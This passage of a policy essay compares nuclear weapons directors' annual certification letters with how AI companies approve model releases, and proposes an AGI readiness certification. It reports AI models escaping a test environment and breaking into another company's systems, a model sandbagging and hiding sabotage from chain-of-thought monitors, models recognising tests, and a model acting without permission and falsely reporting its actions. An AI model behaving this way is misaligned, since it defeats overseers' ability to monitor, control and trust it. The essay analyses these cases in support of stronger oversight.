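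An annual assessment cannot settle either argument, because it covers only tests that would resolve a problem with an existing weapon. Trump could order a test to match China, or to study electronics, without contradicting any director unless he also claimed that the weapons were unreliable.

This limit protects the directors, because a president who wants a test for other reasons does not need to pressure them into finding a fault. It also means that opponents of testing need arguments beyond the letters, about what other countries would do and whether laboratory experiments could answer Luckey's question.

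### Do directors resist pressure or follow the money?

One reading of this history is that directors say what they believe even when a president would prefer to hear something else. Agnew and Batzel opposed Carter's treaty, and Robinson weakened Clinton's case in the Senate. In January 2010 two directors criticized a study that suited an administration reluctant to build new warheads.

The other reading is that their advice follows their laboratories' interest in funding. The accusation is old. In June 1978 FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, supported Carter's five-year ban and disputed the directors' belief that the weapons laboratories had to stay open indefinitely. The argument fits the later episodes too:

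1. When testing was central to the laboratories' work, Agnew and Batzel said that testing was necessary.
2. When the government offered to pay for an alternative, the directors accepted a ban.
3. When the large new facilities were mostly built and the laboratories lacked design work, the directors supported a new warhead.
4. When the administration offered a larger budget, the directors said they were pleased with it.

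The best reply is that the laboratories' technical abilities changed along with the money. They could simulate a weapon much better in 2000 than in 1978, so a director who followed the evidence should also have become more willing to accept a ban. Requests for money can also be honest. A doctor who says she cannot rule out a fracture without an X-ray may be right even if her clinic charges for X-rays.

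The directors of Los Alamos and Livermore differed in 1999, and in the 2005 cycle they disagreed over whether their scientific tools were adequate. If they had simply wanted more funding, both would probably have complained about the tools.

However, each time the directors publicly resisted political pressure, their position served the laboratories' interests or at least did not harm them. They also had powerful allies each time, in the Pentagon or in Congress. There is no clear public case of a director telling a president something that was both unwelcome to him and against the laboratory's interests. The record therefore suggests that directors are willing to disagree with presidents, but nobody outside the classified process has seen whether they are equally willing to disagree with their own institutions.

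People who have spent 30 years designing weapons are likely to think that weapons need designers. The companies that run the laboratories choose directors from this group, so a director could give a sincere opinion that still leans toward the laboratory's interests. Rules against retaliation don't address that kind of bias, but using reviewers with different backgrounds might.

Directors also lend their names to government policy when it suits the laboratories. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Security* page lists an April 3, 2025 item headed "DOE National Lab and Nuclear Weapons Directors Voice Support for Commonsense Permitting Reforms." A week earlier, Wright had announced that he was removing red tape at the laboratories. Such an endorsement is little evidence of how the directors judge warheads, but a director who often appears in the department's publicity may find it more awkward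 to send the Secretary bad news.

### Evidence that would separate the two readings

The two readings are hard to tell apart because, in most years, a director who follows the evidence and one who wants to protect the Stockpile Stewardship Program would both report that the weapons are reliable and that the program needs money. Someone with access to the letters would have to look for cases where the two directors would report different things.

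| What to compare | If directors follow the evidence | If advice follows funding |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence before and after a budget cut | Changes only if the cut removed data | Falls soon after the cut |
| Directors and outside reviewers with the same data | Differences go in both directions | Directors usually see more need for spending |
| Requests for new facilities | Some letters say a planned facility is unnecessary | No letter ever does |
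| Causes of missing data | Includes the laboratory's own mistakes | Usually blames the budget |
| Private letters and public statements | Same conclusions and caveats | Public statements change with the audience |

GAO could start with the gap between the 2010 plan and the funding Congress later provided. It could compare the directors' letters from before and after the gap appeared, along with the inspection data for the same years. If a director's confidence in a warhead fell while its inspection data stayed the same, the budget would be the likely explanation.

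Plutonium pit production is a newer test of the directors' judgment, because the laboratories' financial interests are changing again. NNSA would receive about $35 billion of the Energy Department's $54 billion budget request for fiscal 2027. At the May hearing, Senator Deb Fischer said the agency's mission was shifting its focus from stewardship to production. Wright said the goal was to make 100 pits at Los Alamos by the end of the Trump administration. Spaulding and Asplund argue that NNSA is cutting corners on safety and bypassing financial oversight to speed up pit production.

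Los Alamos would gain from alarm about old pits, so JASON's 2026 finding that the plutonium is aging slowly is a useful outside comparison. If the director expresses growing concern about old pits in the annual letters while JASON and Livermore, working from the same data, do not, the funding explanation would look much stronger. If the director's concern does not grow despite that incentive, it would be the best evidence so far of independence.

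### Thirty years without a call for a test

No public source shows a director reporting in an annual assessment that a nuclear test was necessary. Officials have said this has never happened. At the May hearing, Senator Jack Reed said the NNSA administrator and the laboratory directors had found no technical need for testing for 25 consecutive years. Moniz's count goes back to 1996. The starting dates may differ only because NNSA did not exist until 2000.

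A secret call for a test is unlikely. The two Secretaries would have had to state it in their joint letter to the President, and members of Congress from both parties would have read it. Some of them would have had strong reasons to make it public, at least in general terms.

The record is much less informative about whether the directors would report a need for a test if there were one. Suppose that each year, independently, there is a 2% chance that a weapon develops a problem only a test can resolve. Perfectly honest directors would then have a 0.98^30, or about 55%, chance of never requesting a test in 30 years, compared with 100% for directors too timid to request one. Because 30 years without a request is less than twice as likely with timid directors as with honest ones, it barely helps to tell the two apart.

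| Yearly chance of a problem that needs a test | Chance of 30 quiet years from honest directors |
|---|---|
| 1% | 74% |
| 2% | 55% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 10% | 4% |

The table also shows that a clean record is weak evidence about the weapons themselves. Even if every director was honest and detected every problem, 30 years without one would be fairly unsurprising at a yearly risk of 5%. The surveillance data and simulations are better evidence of reliability.

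The statute's threshold is also very high, because it is nearly always possible to repair, replace or retire a weapon instead of testing it. A director could be very worried about a warhead and still truthfully report that no test was necessary, so the lesser warnings are more useful than the answer on testing. These include warnings that confidence in a weapon type has fallen, that something is preventing accurate assessment, or that a test would be valuable but not essential. If 30 years of letters contained none of these either, we would have good reason to suspect that directors were holding back. GAO's account of disagreements in the 2005 cycle suggests that directors have been franker than that in their letters.

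### Signs of a compromised letter

A director who gives in to pressure is unlikely to write something plainly false, because the technical staff, the red team and the other laboratories would notice. Leaving out a doubt or choosing more reassuring wording would be easier. Readers with the right clearances should look for changes in the assessments that the evidence doesn't explain.

| Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation | What would settle it |
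|---|---|---|
| Confidence in a weapon rises without new data | Staff found a better way to analyze old data | The calculations of margin and uncertainty for both years |
| A doubt in the technical report is missing from the letter | Staff resolved it in the meantime | A dated record of how they resolved it |
| The list of useful tests grows just after a president calls for testing | The order prompted staff to think about tests more carefully | Whether anyone had proposed those tests earlier |
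| The letter gives political reasons for or against a test | The director wanted to add context | Whether the technical answer holds up without them |
| Every shortage matches a project the administration already supports | The budget reflects real needs | Whether each shortage affects a particular judgment |
| Two laboratories suddenly use the same wording | They worked from the same data | Earlier drafts and NNSA's comments on them |

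One sign of political pressure would rarely be enough, because a director might have good reasons to become more confident in the same year that the President wanted reassurance. But if the director dropped a caveat from the letter, the red team objected and nobody could produce a new calculation, the committees should ask the director in a closed hearing to explain the change.

The ban on altering letters does not cover drafts, so the laboratories should keep every draft they show to anyone outside, along with the comments they receive.

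The letters due on December 1, 2026, deserve particular attention because they are probably the directors' first since Trump's order. Congressional staff could compare them weapon by weapon with the previous year's letters and ask for the evidence behind every change in confidence or in the list of useful tests.

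## Who signs off on advanced AI systems today

In the United States, the companies that build the most capable AI systems decide for themselves whether to release them. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a procedure for this. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee has the final say. At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the decision with one other employee. Neither procedure requires anyone to sign a personal statement that a system is safe enough. Federal law guarantees that the government receives a laboratory director's letter unaltered, but neither procedure guarantees this for the company's judgment.

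### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which dates from April 2025, covers abilities that could cause severe harm in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" level would significantly increase an existing danger. At the "Critical" level, it could create a danger with no precedent. A release decision works as follows:

1. Staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal review panel.
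2. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper study, for example by experts who try to misuse it.
3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff describe the planned safeguards and the remaining risk in a second report.
4. The group recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards.
5. The chief executive or designee decides, and accepts whatever risk remains.
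6. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has little power of its own. Company leaders appoint its chair and members to one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. The board committee may ask for reports, but the framework doesn't require the group's recommendations to be sent to the committee automatically. Outside experts take part only if OpenAI or the group wants them.

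For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish what it tested, what it found and why it went ahead, though it may redact or summarize the details. Employees can request a summary of the advisory group's recommendation, but OpenAI does not promise to publish the recommendation, so outsiders may not know whether the company followed it.

OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI wrote that standard and decides whether its safeguards meet it, whereas the military writes the requirements for a warhead. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. To do so, it would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the competitor and judge that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased.

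On August 18, 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fit the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it goes to customers. The company had also begun using safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

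Under the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews every covered release. The November post says only that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. This could be loose wording, or it could mean that the group now reviews fewer decisions.

### How Anthropic decides

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on July 8. It commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and the riskiest of those it uses only internally. Anthropic's experts draft the report and ask colleagues to look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with any plans that depend on it.

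They send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the board. At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted report. Board members can therefore read staff objections for themselves, and employees can tell if the public version leaves out something important.

The board and the Trust normally learn of the decision after the two executives have made it. They must approve the report in advance only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

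Anthropic must get an outside review of a report only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would need to judge the risk. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is roughly doubling the pace of AI progress. The research organization GovAI calls this "a very high bar" in its analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

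The Trust can also request a review. It gained that power in April, along with the power to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's version history (2026). Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff, and they may publish their criticisms as long as they protect confidential information.

However, outside reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board and the Trust do, and then have 30 days to comment. The chief executive has usually approved it by then. At a weapons laboratory, a red team reports before the director signs, when its criticism can still change the letter. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, but those reviews would still come after the executives' approval.

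The policy also makes demanding safety recommendations for the whole industry but holds Anthropic to a looser standard. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone, because less careful competitors might take the lead. Its own reports must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, so it could report that the industry is creating an unacceptable danger and still release a model. This is more candid than pretending the danger is small, but it leaves a value judgment about public risk to two company employees.

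Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February 24 and July 8, one of which revised the threshold for help with new biological and chemical weapons. Frequent changes make sense while the evidence is developing so quickly. The board must approve changes after consulting the Trust, and the company publishes them, but Anthropic still sets the standard and judges itself against it.

Measuring a model against that standard is also difficult. In February, the company decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed an earlier threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out had become harder and required more subjective judgment than it would have liked.

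### Releasing GPT-6 Astra

The first of OpenAI's two big decisions in September 2026 was to release a model it had placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. On August 7, OpenAI had announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that level for Astra, a model still in development. In July, other OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites Astra's possible Critical rating and the July incident as reasons to strengthen monitoring and containment. Constantin reported that the new monitoring required about 20% more computing power.

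OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the Critical rating on September 1. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen some of those flaws in training, staff built a second test from 20 newer ones in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account.

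This is strong evidence that Astra is dangerous in the wrong hands, since one working attack is enough to prove the ability. Proving that the model will behave safely is much harder, and the evidence for that was mostly a comparison with OpenAI's previous model:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful cyber requests designed to get around its rules | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to break into off-limits systems in a trap test | 56% | 0% |
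| Warnings about more serious misbehavior in over 54,000 simulated coding tasks | Baseline | About half as many |

Astra did better on all three, but an attacker can keep trying. If ten attempts were independent, the chance that at least one would get past a 91.5% refusal rate is 1 − 0.915^10, or about 59%. The refusal rate covers only the model's own behavior, and OpenAI also uses automatic filters and looks for accounts that misuse the model.

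The 0% result does not show that Astra would never attack an off-limits system. If OpenAI had run 100 trap tests, for example, a model that misbehaved 3% of the time would have had about a 5% chance of passing them all. A model may also behave better because it recognizes a test. Six days after the release, OpenAI updated its technical report on the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), to caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

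The most worrying result concerned monitoring. OpenAI looks for signs of misbehavior in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, says Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught and could sometimes hide sabotage. This weakness affects the other evidence too, because a certifier who relies on test scores needs to know whether a low score reflects a real lack of ability.

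OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this result. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, the company has since called for developers to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new capability threshold. The first criterion is the ability to monitor the model. Astra shows that this criterion would be demanding, because the model became harder to monitor even as its other safety results improved.

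Outside organizations also tested the model. The contents list of OpenAI's system card includes evaluations by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations. In these attacks, someone tampers with software that other people will install. OpenAI's trap test suggested the opposite. Both results may be right because the tests covered different situations, but someone who saw only OpenAI's would have been too optimistic.

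OpenAI concluded that the safeguards were good enough and released Astra on September 3 despite its Critical rating. The rating brought stricter safeguards and restrictions on the most dangerous uses. OpenAI limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, with wider access for defenders to follow. In November, it gave the same rating to a specialized model that finds and exploits security flaws, and released it to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

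*Path to Astra* states its conclusion as what "we believe," but does not name who approved the release or report what the Safety Advisory Group recommended. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the rules before any model reached the Critical level. *Path to Astra* mentions no new edition, so the company appears to have judged its most dangerous model by rules it had called outdated two weeks earlier.

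### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks after that release, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The company had designed the model to handle long tasks with little human involvement. Mint, relaying a report in the Wall Street Journal, described three problems from internal tests:

- The model sometimes continued a task without asking for permission.
- It used outside tools when doing so was unsafe.
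- It sometimes gave users a false account of what it had or had not done.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had improved in some respects but "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. She also said that OpenAI wanted a model that would keep working on difficult tasks, but that a more persistent model may also be more likely to ignore limits that block its progress.

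OpenAI's decision to hold back a new model is better evidence of restraint than a written promise, because it meant going without a new product. The news came the day before the company's annual developer conference, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. No US law required OpenAI to hold the model back. In November the company confirmed that it did so because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

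But an outsider cannot check the judgment. Neither news report gives the model's failure rate or an acceptable rate, so the model may have narrowly missed a fixed standard, or executives may have made a broader decision after a difficult summer. On November 17, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers a later version of Astra. Results for both versions on the same tests would help show whether the model had improved or OpenAI had lowered its standard.

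Jain came closest to vouching for the result by name, since she explained the decision in public. She also oversees the people who study the most dangerous capabilities. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. She is therefore the person to ask about the evidence, but the framework leaves the decision to the chief executive or designee.

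### Voluntary outside checks

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to hosting embedded evaluators, people from other organizations who would work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. They could see problems while staff can still fix them, and would not have to rely on a finished report. But a pledge creates little legal obligation, and a company could stop cooperating with an evaluator it found troublesome.

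On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, so the government cannot use it to block a release or punish a company for ignoring an auditor.

### State, federal and European rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has more force. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report on each new frontier model when they release it. It also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit this law and the European Union's code of practice.

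The ban on false statements is probably the closest US law comes to holding someone responsible for a bad certification. But the company pays the penalty, not the executive who approved the statement, and the company still chooses most of the standards in its framework.

Other state measures concentrate on disclosure and auditing:

- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.
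- Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, which would give someone outside the company a regular opportunity to challenge its claims.
- California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state designate private organizations to certify AI developers.
- California's AB 1405, as introduced the same year, would have made AI auditors register with the state.

The European Union has stronger powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents about a general-purpose model, test the model and order a company to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines since August 2, 2026. Companies that sign the code of practice agree to give the Commission's AI Office a safety report on each of their riskiest models. Companies do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, so the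 Commission would usually have to act after the model was in use.

In September 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would create a testing program in the Department of Energy, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, and bar companies from deploying advanced AI systems unless they took part. Officials would then have their own test results and depend less on what companies say about their systems.

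### The same five questions

The table compares the two company procedures with the California and European rules.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | California's transparency act | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs? | The chief executive or designee decides, with no personal statement | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve, with no personal statement | The company, with no named signer | The company, with no named signer |
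| Against what standard? | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe risk | Benefits justify the risks | Mostly the company's own framework | The AI Act, and the code for companies that sign it |
| Who challenges? | The Safety Advisory Group, and outsiders if OpenAI wants them | Staff, and outside reviewers in limited cases | No required outside reviewer | The Commission can test the model |
| Who receives it unaltered? | Nobody outside the company by right | The board, the Trust and at least 200 employees | The public version may have redactions | The AI Office, from companies that sign the code |
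| Who protects the signer? | A company policy on raising concerns | A company ban on retaliation | A whistleblower law covering safety staff | Whistleblower laws covering people who report violations |

A laboratory director may need protection from officials who dislike a warning, but a chief executive who approves an AI release is usually doing what investors and customers want. At an AI company, the people who need protection are those who might object, such as the members of the Safety Advisory Group, Jain, or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer.

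Anthropic promises to protect staff who report violations of its policy, and a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one board member. It also promises not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. But the policy gives the Responsible Scaling Officer no fixed term and no protection from removal, and it has no rule for settling the disagreement if the officer refuses to approve a release the chief executive wants.

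## Drafting a readiness certification for AGI

Published plans for a national or international AGI project borrow a good deal from nuclear institutions, but the better-known plans do not appear to cite the annual stockpile assessments, though a less prominent one may. Adapting the directors' letters to AI therefore depends mostly on inference from how the weapons laboratories work.

### What the project proposals include

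In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the commission also wanted the executive branch to have broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. A writer in Lawfare thought the Apollo space program would be a better model because a program like it would involve more of society.

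Private companies would probably do much of the work in either case. In "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, perhaps through defense contracts or a joint venture. *USG Role in Advanced AI Development* reports that participants in a forecasting workshop gave a 34% chance that a government-led project would build the first system to reach an advanced milestone called AIR-10, assuming that a system reached it in the United States by 2035. Of those 34 percentage points, 14 were for a government-led consortium, 9 for a single private contractor and 4 for a government laboratory. The participants were very unsure, with an average 90% range of 11% to 61% for the overall chance of a government-led project.

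Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, comes closest to proposing a certification. Technical teams would present a safety case to a board of experts at four points: before the main training run, after it, before internal use of the model, and before the model got new access to systems, data or computing power. Work could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed, and Congress would make the board's decisions binding. She compares the board to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses power reactors, and to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose advice the Energy Department can reject.

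Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes an organization modeled on Intelsat, which countries created to run communications satellites. The organization would hire one or more companies to develop AGI. Deploying a model would require two-thirds of the votes, weighted by investment, and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founding countries. The United States would have 52% of the equity, so it could not approve a deployment alone. An expert committee would decide, if necessary, when a system had become AGI, but the countries could vote to deploy it without anyone first certifying that it was ready.

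Other proposals rely on regulators. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) would start by making companies notify the government of their largest training runs. Regulators could later gain the power to refuse permission for a training run or a release. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the Hawley-Blumenthal bill for an Energy Department testing program, would give each developer a formal report on the risks. Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress recommendations, including certification procedures. Developers that refused to take part would pay at least $1 million a day. But nobody at the developer would have to sign anything, so the government would get test results without a personal judgment from someone who knew the model well.

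When these planners mention nuclear weapons, they are often concerned with who may use them. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) want oversight "analogous to the nuclear chain of command," so that no one person or group can use superintelligence unchecked. A director's letter addresses a different problem, which is whether the weapon works. An AGI project would need equivalents of both the chain of command and the letter.

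### How AI differs from a warhead

| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Written military requirements | No agreed equivalent |
| Test record | 1,054 past US nuclear tests | Many tests, but few on the newest model |
| Change | Slow aging and occasional repairs | New versions several times a year |
| Use | Almost entirely in storage | Constant, including by people trying to misuse it |
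| Effect of approval on the company | Small | It can start selling the product |

AI developers have one large advantage over weapons laboratory directors because they can run the complete system as often as they like. A director has to infer how an explosive package would behave from simulations, experiments and old records. A developer can also release a model to a few customers first and withdraw it if something goes wrong. This doesn't work if the developer has already published the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), because anyone with a copy can keep running the model.

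Test results are harder to trust for AGI than for warheads, however. A warhead cannot notice that it is on a test flight, but Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that AI models can distinguish tests from real use. A model that recognizes a test might hide its goals or deliberately perform badly. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but never when it recognizes a test, and that it recognizes 90% of tests. Testers will see misbehavior in about 0.2% of their tasks, a tenth of the true rate. Running 100,000 tests instead of 1,000 will make their estimate more precise, but it will still be about 0.2%.

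Sampling also works differently for AI. Inspectors take random warheads apart because one may have a fault that another lacks. Every copy of an AI model has the same weights, so examining more copies would be pointless. The equivalent of stockpile surveillance would be to examine a random sample of the tasks that the model performs for real users.

AI developers also have a much worse financial conflict of interest. A weapons laboratory's operator earns a fairly small fee and isn't paid more when warheads pass. An AI developer may have spent billions of dollars on a model that earns nothing until somebody approves it.

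### When to sign

A yearly letter would be too slow for certifying AGI. Los Alamos National Laboratory's letter takes nearly 14 months, according to the laboratory's *Foundation of stockpile confidence*. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that the length of the tasks AI systems can usually complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, was doubling every 4.2 months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put the doubling time at roughly four months.

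At four months per doubling, a 14-month cycle covers:

14 ÷ 4 = 3.5 doublings

2^3.5 = about 11.3

If the best systems could handle an eight-hour task when the work began, they could handle a 90-hour task by the time the letter was ready, about 11 times as long. With the institute's estimate, the factor is about 10.

| Time from first test to signature | Growth in task length |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times |
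| 3 months | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times |
| 14 months | 11.3 times |

Task length is only a rough guide to danger, and the trend may not last. A finished model also doesn't become eleven times more capable during its assessment, although better tools can make it more useful. The main problem is that by the time the assessors finish, the company will have built and perhaps released several newer models, so the letter would describe a system few people still used.

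Events should therefore trigger a new certification, and one should also take place on a regular date even if no such event occurs. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that technical teams report at fixed intervals, such as every three months, and also whenever a model shows a listed ability or "effective compute" grows by a set amount. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in the algorithms. She notes that OpenAI's safety framework then called for tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If effective compute grew 16 times, OpenAI's rule would trigger four rounds of tests, Anthropic's two and Google DeepMind's one.

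A certification law could combine her triggers with her checkpoints:

| Event | What the signer must assess |
|---|---|
| A training run above a set size | Whether staff can contain and monitor the model during training |
| First internal use | Whether it is safe to give the model company data and tools |
| Release to customers | Whether the safeguards work for the proposed uses |
| New tools or permissions | Whether the previous findings still apply |
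| A serious incident or listed dangerous ability | Whether use should stop |
| Three months since the last letter | Whether real use has matched the tests |

The first two events matter because a company can lose control of a model, or thieves can steal it, before any customer sees it. A certification required only for public release would come too late to prevent either problem.

Some discoveries are too urgent to wait for a letter. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends copying CRITIC, the system that US agencies use to send urgent intelligence to the President. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. She would also let any technical employee pause a training run, but longer pauses would need more senior approval. The employee who carried out pause requests would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate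 people.

### Who should sign

| Signer | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| Company head | Controls the staff, budget and release date | Has the strongest incentive to approve |
| Separate safety officer | Knows the evidence and has no sales to make | Depends on the company for staff and a job |
| Civil servant | Has no stake in the product and answers to the public | Depends on the company for information |

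The separate safety officer is probably the best choice. Someone inside the company can read the test records, question the people who built the model and notice which experiments they abandoned. A civil servant would need months to learn as much about each new version.

Laboratory directors also run their companies, but the head of an AI company faces far more financial pressure to approve.

The company head should still sign something, such as a short second statement confirming that the safety officer saw all the relevant evidence and received the staff, time and computing power they requested, or explaining why not. The head could not then easily blame the officer if evidence turned out to be missing.

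### The question and the standard

The certification question should be whether a particular version of the system, with particular safeguards and for particular uses, stays within limits that an official has set. "Is this system safe?" is a worse question because an honest expert could answer it either way.

The letter has to identify the exact version of the model it certifies. *Certified Safe* (2024) warns that a company might release a completely different model from the one regulators approved, leave out the required safeguards, or use a model secretly inside the company. The letter should therefore include a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. It should also list the tools the model can use, since a model that can only answer questions is less dangerous than the same model with access to a bank account.

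Setting limits is harder. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's requirement that reactor designers show they expect large core meltdowns less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody has a comparably good method for estimating how likely an AI disaster is. She acknowledges that experts and professional forecasters disagree enormously about that chance, though she thinks estimates for the next stage of a project would be more accurate than long-range ones.

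The limits should therefore cover behavior that testers can count, such as how often a model tries to enter a system it has no permission to use. For catastrophic risks, the signer should give an estimate, a range and the reasons for it, so that reviewers have something specific to dispute. The level of a dangerous ability that staff must report should also be lower than the level at which they must stop. Otherwise, officials might first hear of a problem when it is already intolerable.

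Each year, the directors must say whether a nuclear test is necessary to resolve a doubt. The equivalent question for AI is whether resolving a doubt requires a test that the company has not run. Most AI tests cost little compared with a nuclear explosion, so a "yes" should normally delay the release. A signer who answers "no" should have to explain why, which the stockpile law does not require of directors.

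### What counts as evidence

The signer should receive the full results of every test, including the number of attempts and failures. The signer should give the most weight to tests the training team has never seen, because a model can do well on familiar problems without having the ability or restraint those problems are meant to measure.

Many tests are also too easy to be informative. Hastings-Woodhouse wants more "limit evals," which measure abilities sufficient to cause large-scale damage, such as guiding an amateur through every step of making and using a biological weapon. These tests would be expensive, but if a company tests only whether a model can answer textbook questions, people will still disagree about whether a high score means the model is dangerous.

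*Certified Safe* also raises the possibility that a company will not want to report bad results honestly. Suppose an unsafe model has a 30% chance of passing a test by luck. If the company tries five slightly different versions of the test, it has an 83% chance of getting at least one pass to put in the letter. Requiring staff to register each test before they run it would make such selective reporting easier to detect.

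For a model already in use, the best evidence would come from its real work. Reviewers could sample that work at random each week and compare the rate of misbehavior with the rate in tests. A higher rate in real use might mean the model had detected the tests or that customers were giving it different tasks from those in the tests. Either way, the signer would need to reconsider the letter. Privacy would limit the sampling, especially for government users, whose contracts often forbid a company from keeping any data.

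### Who should challenge it

A rival AI developer would have the kind of expertise that lets Los Alamos and Livermore check each other. Its staff might, for example, recognize a mistake that had inflated a test score because they had made the same mistake themselves. But the rival would also gain by delaying a competitor's product or learning how it worked. If the companies agreed to review each other leniently, their reviews would be worthless.

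A state institute would not have these commercial motives and could use classified information about threats, but it may struggle to hire people who could earn far more at a developer. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new federally funded research center that could compete with industry for staff and would study how to measure and evaluate AI models. The weapons laboratories belong to the same legal category, but this center would judge other organizations' systems instead of its own.

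The government could also use its existing laboratories. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, points out that the Energy Department's contractors are accustomed to protecting secrets, that its laboratories have three of the world's fastest supercomputers, and that they can help several companies while protecting each one's intellectual property. A laboratory that was also developing AI for the government would be less suitable, because it might review its own project or a competing one.

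A state institute should therefore lead the challenge and borrow specialists from rival developers for narrow questions. A rival's expert could check whether a monitoring method works without seeing the rest of the model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* proposes similar cooperation, in which the leading companies would disclose their plans in confidence and develop shared safety protocols.

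The institute should run its own tests, with enough access and computing power to do them properly, and send its findings directly to the official who will make the decision. A red team at a weapons laboratory reports only to the director it is criticizing, and AGI certification should avoid copying this part of the stockpile system above all.

### Delivering the letter

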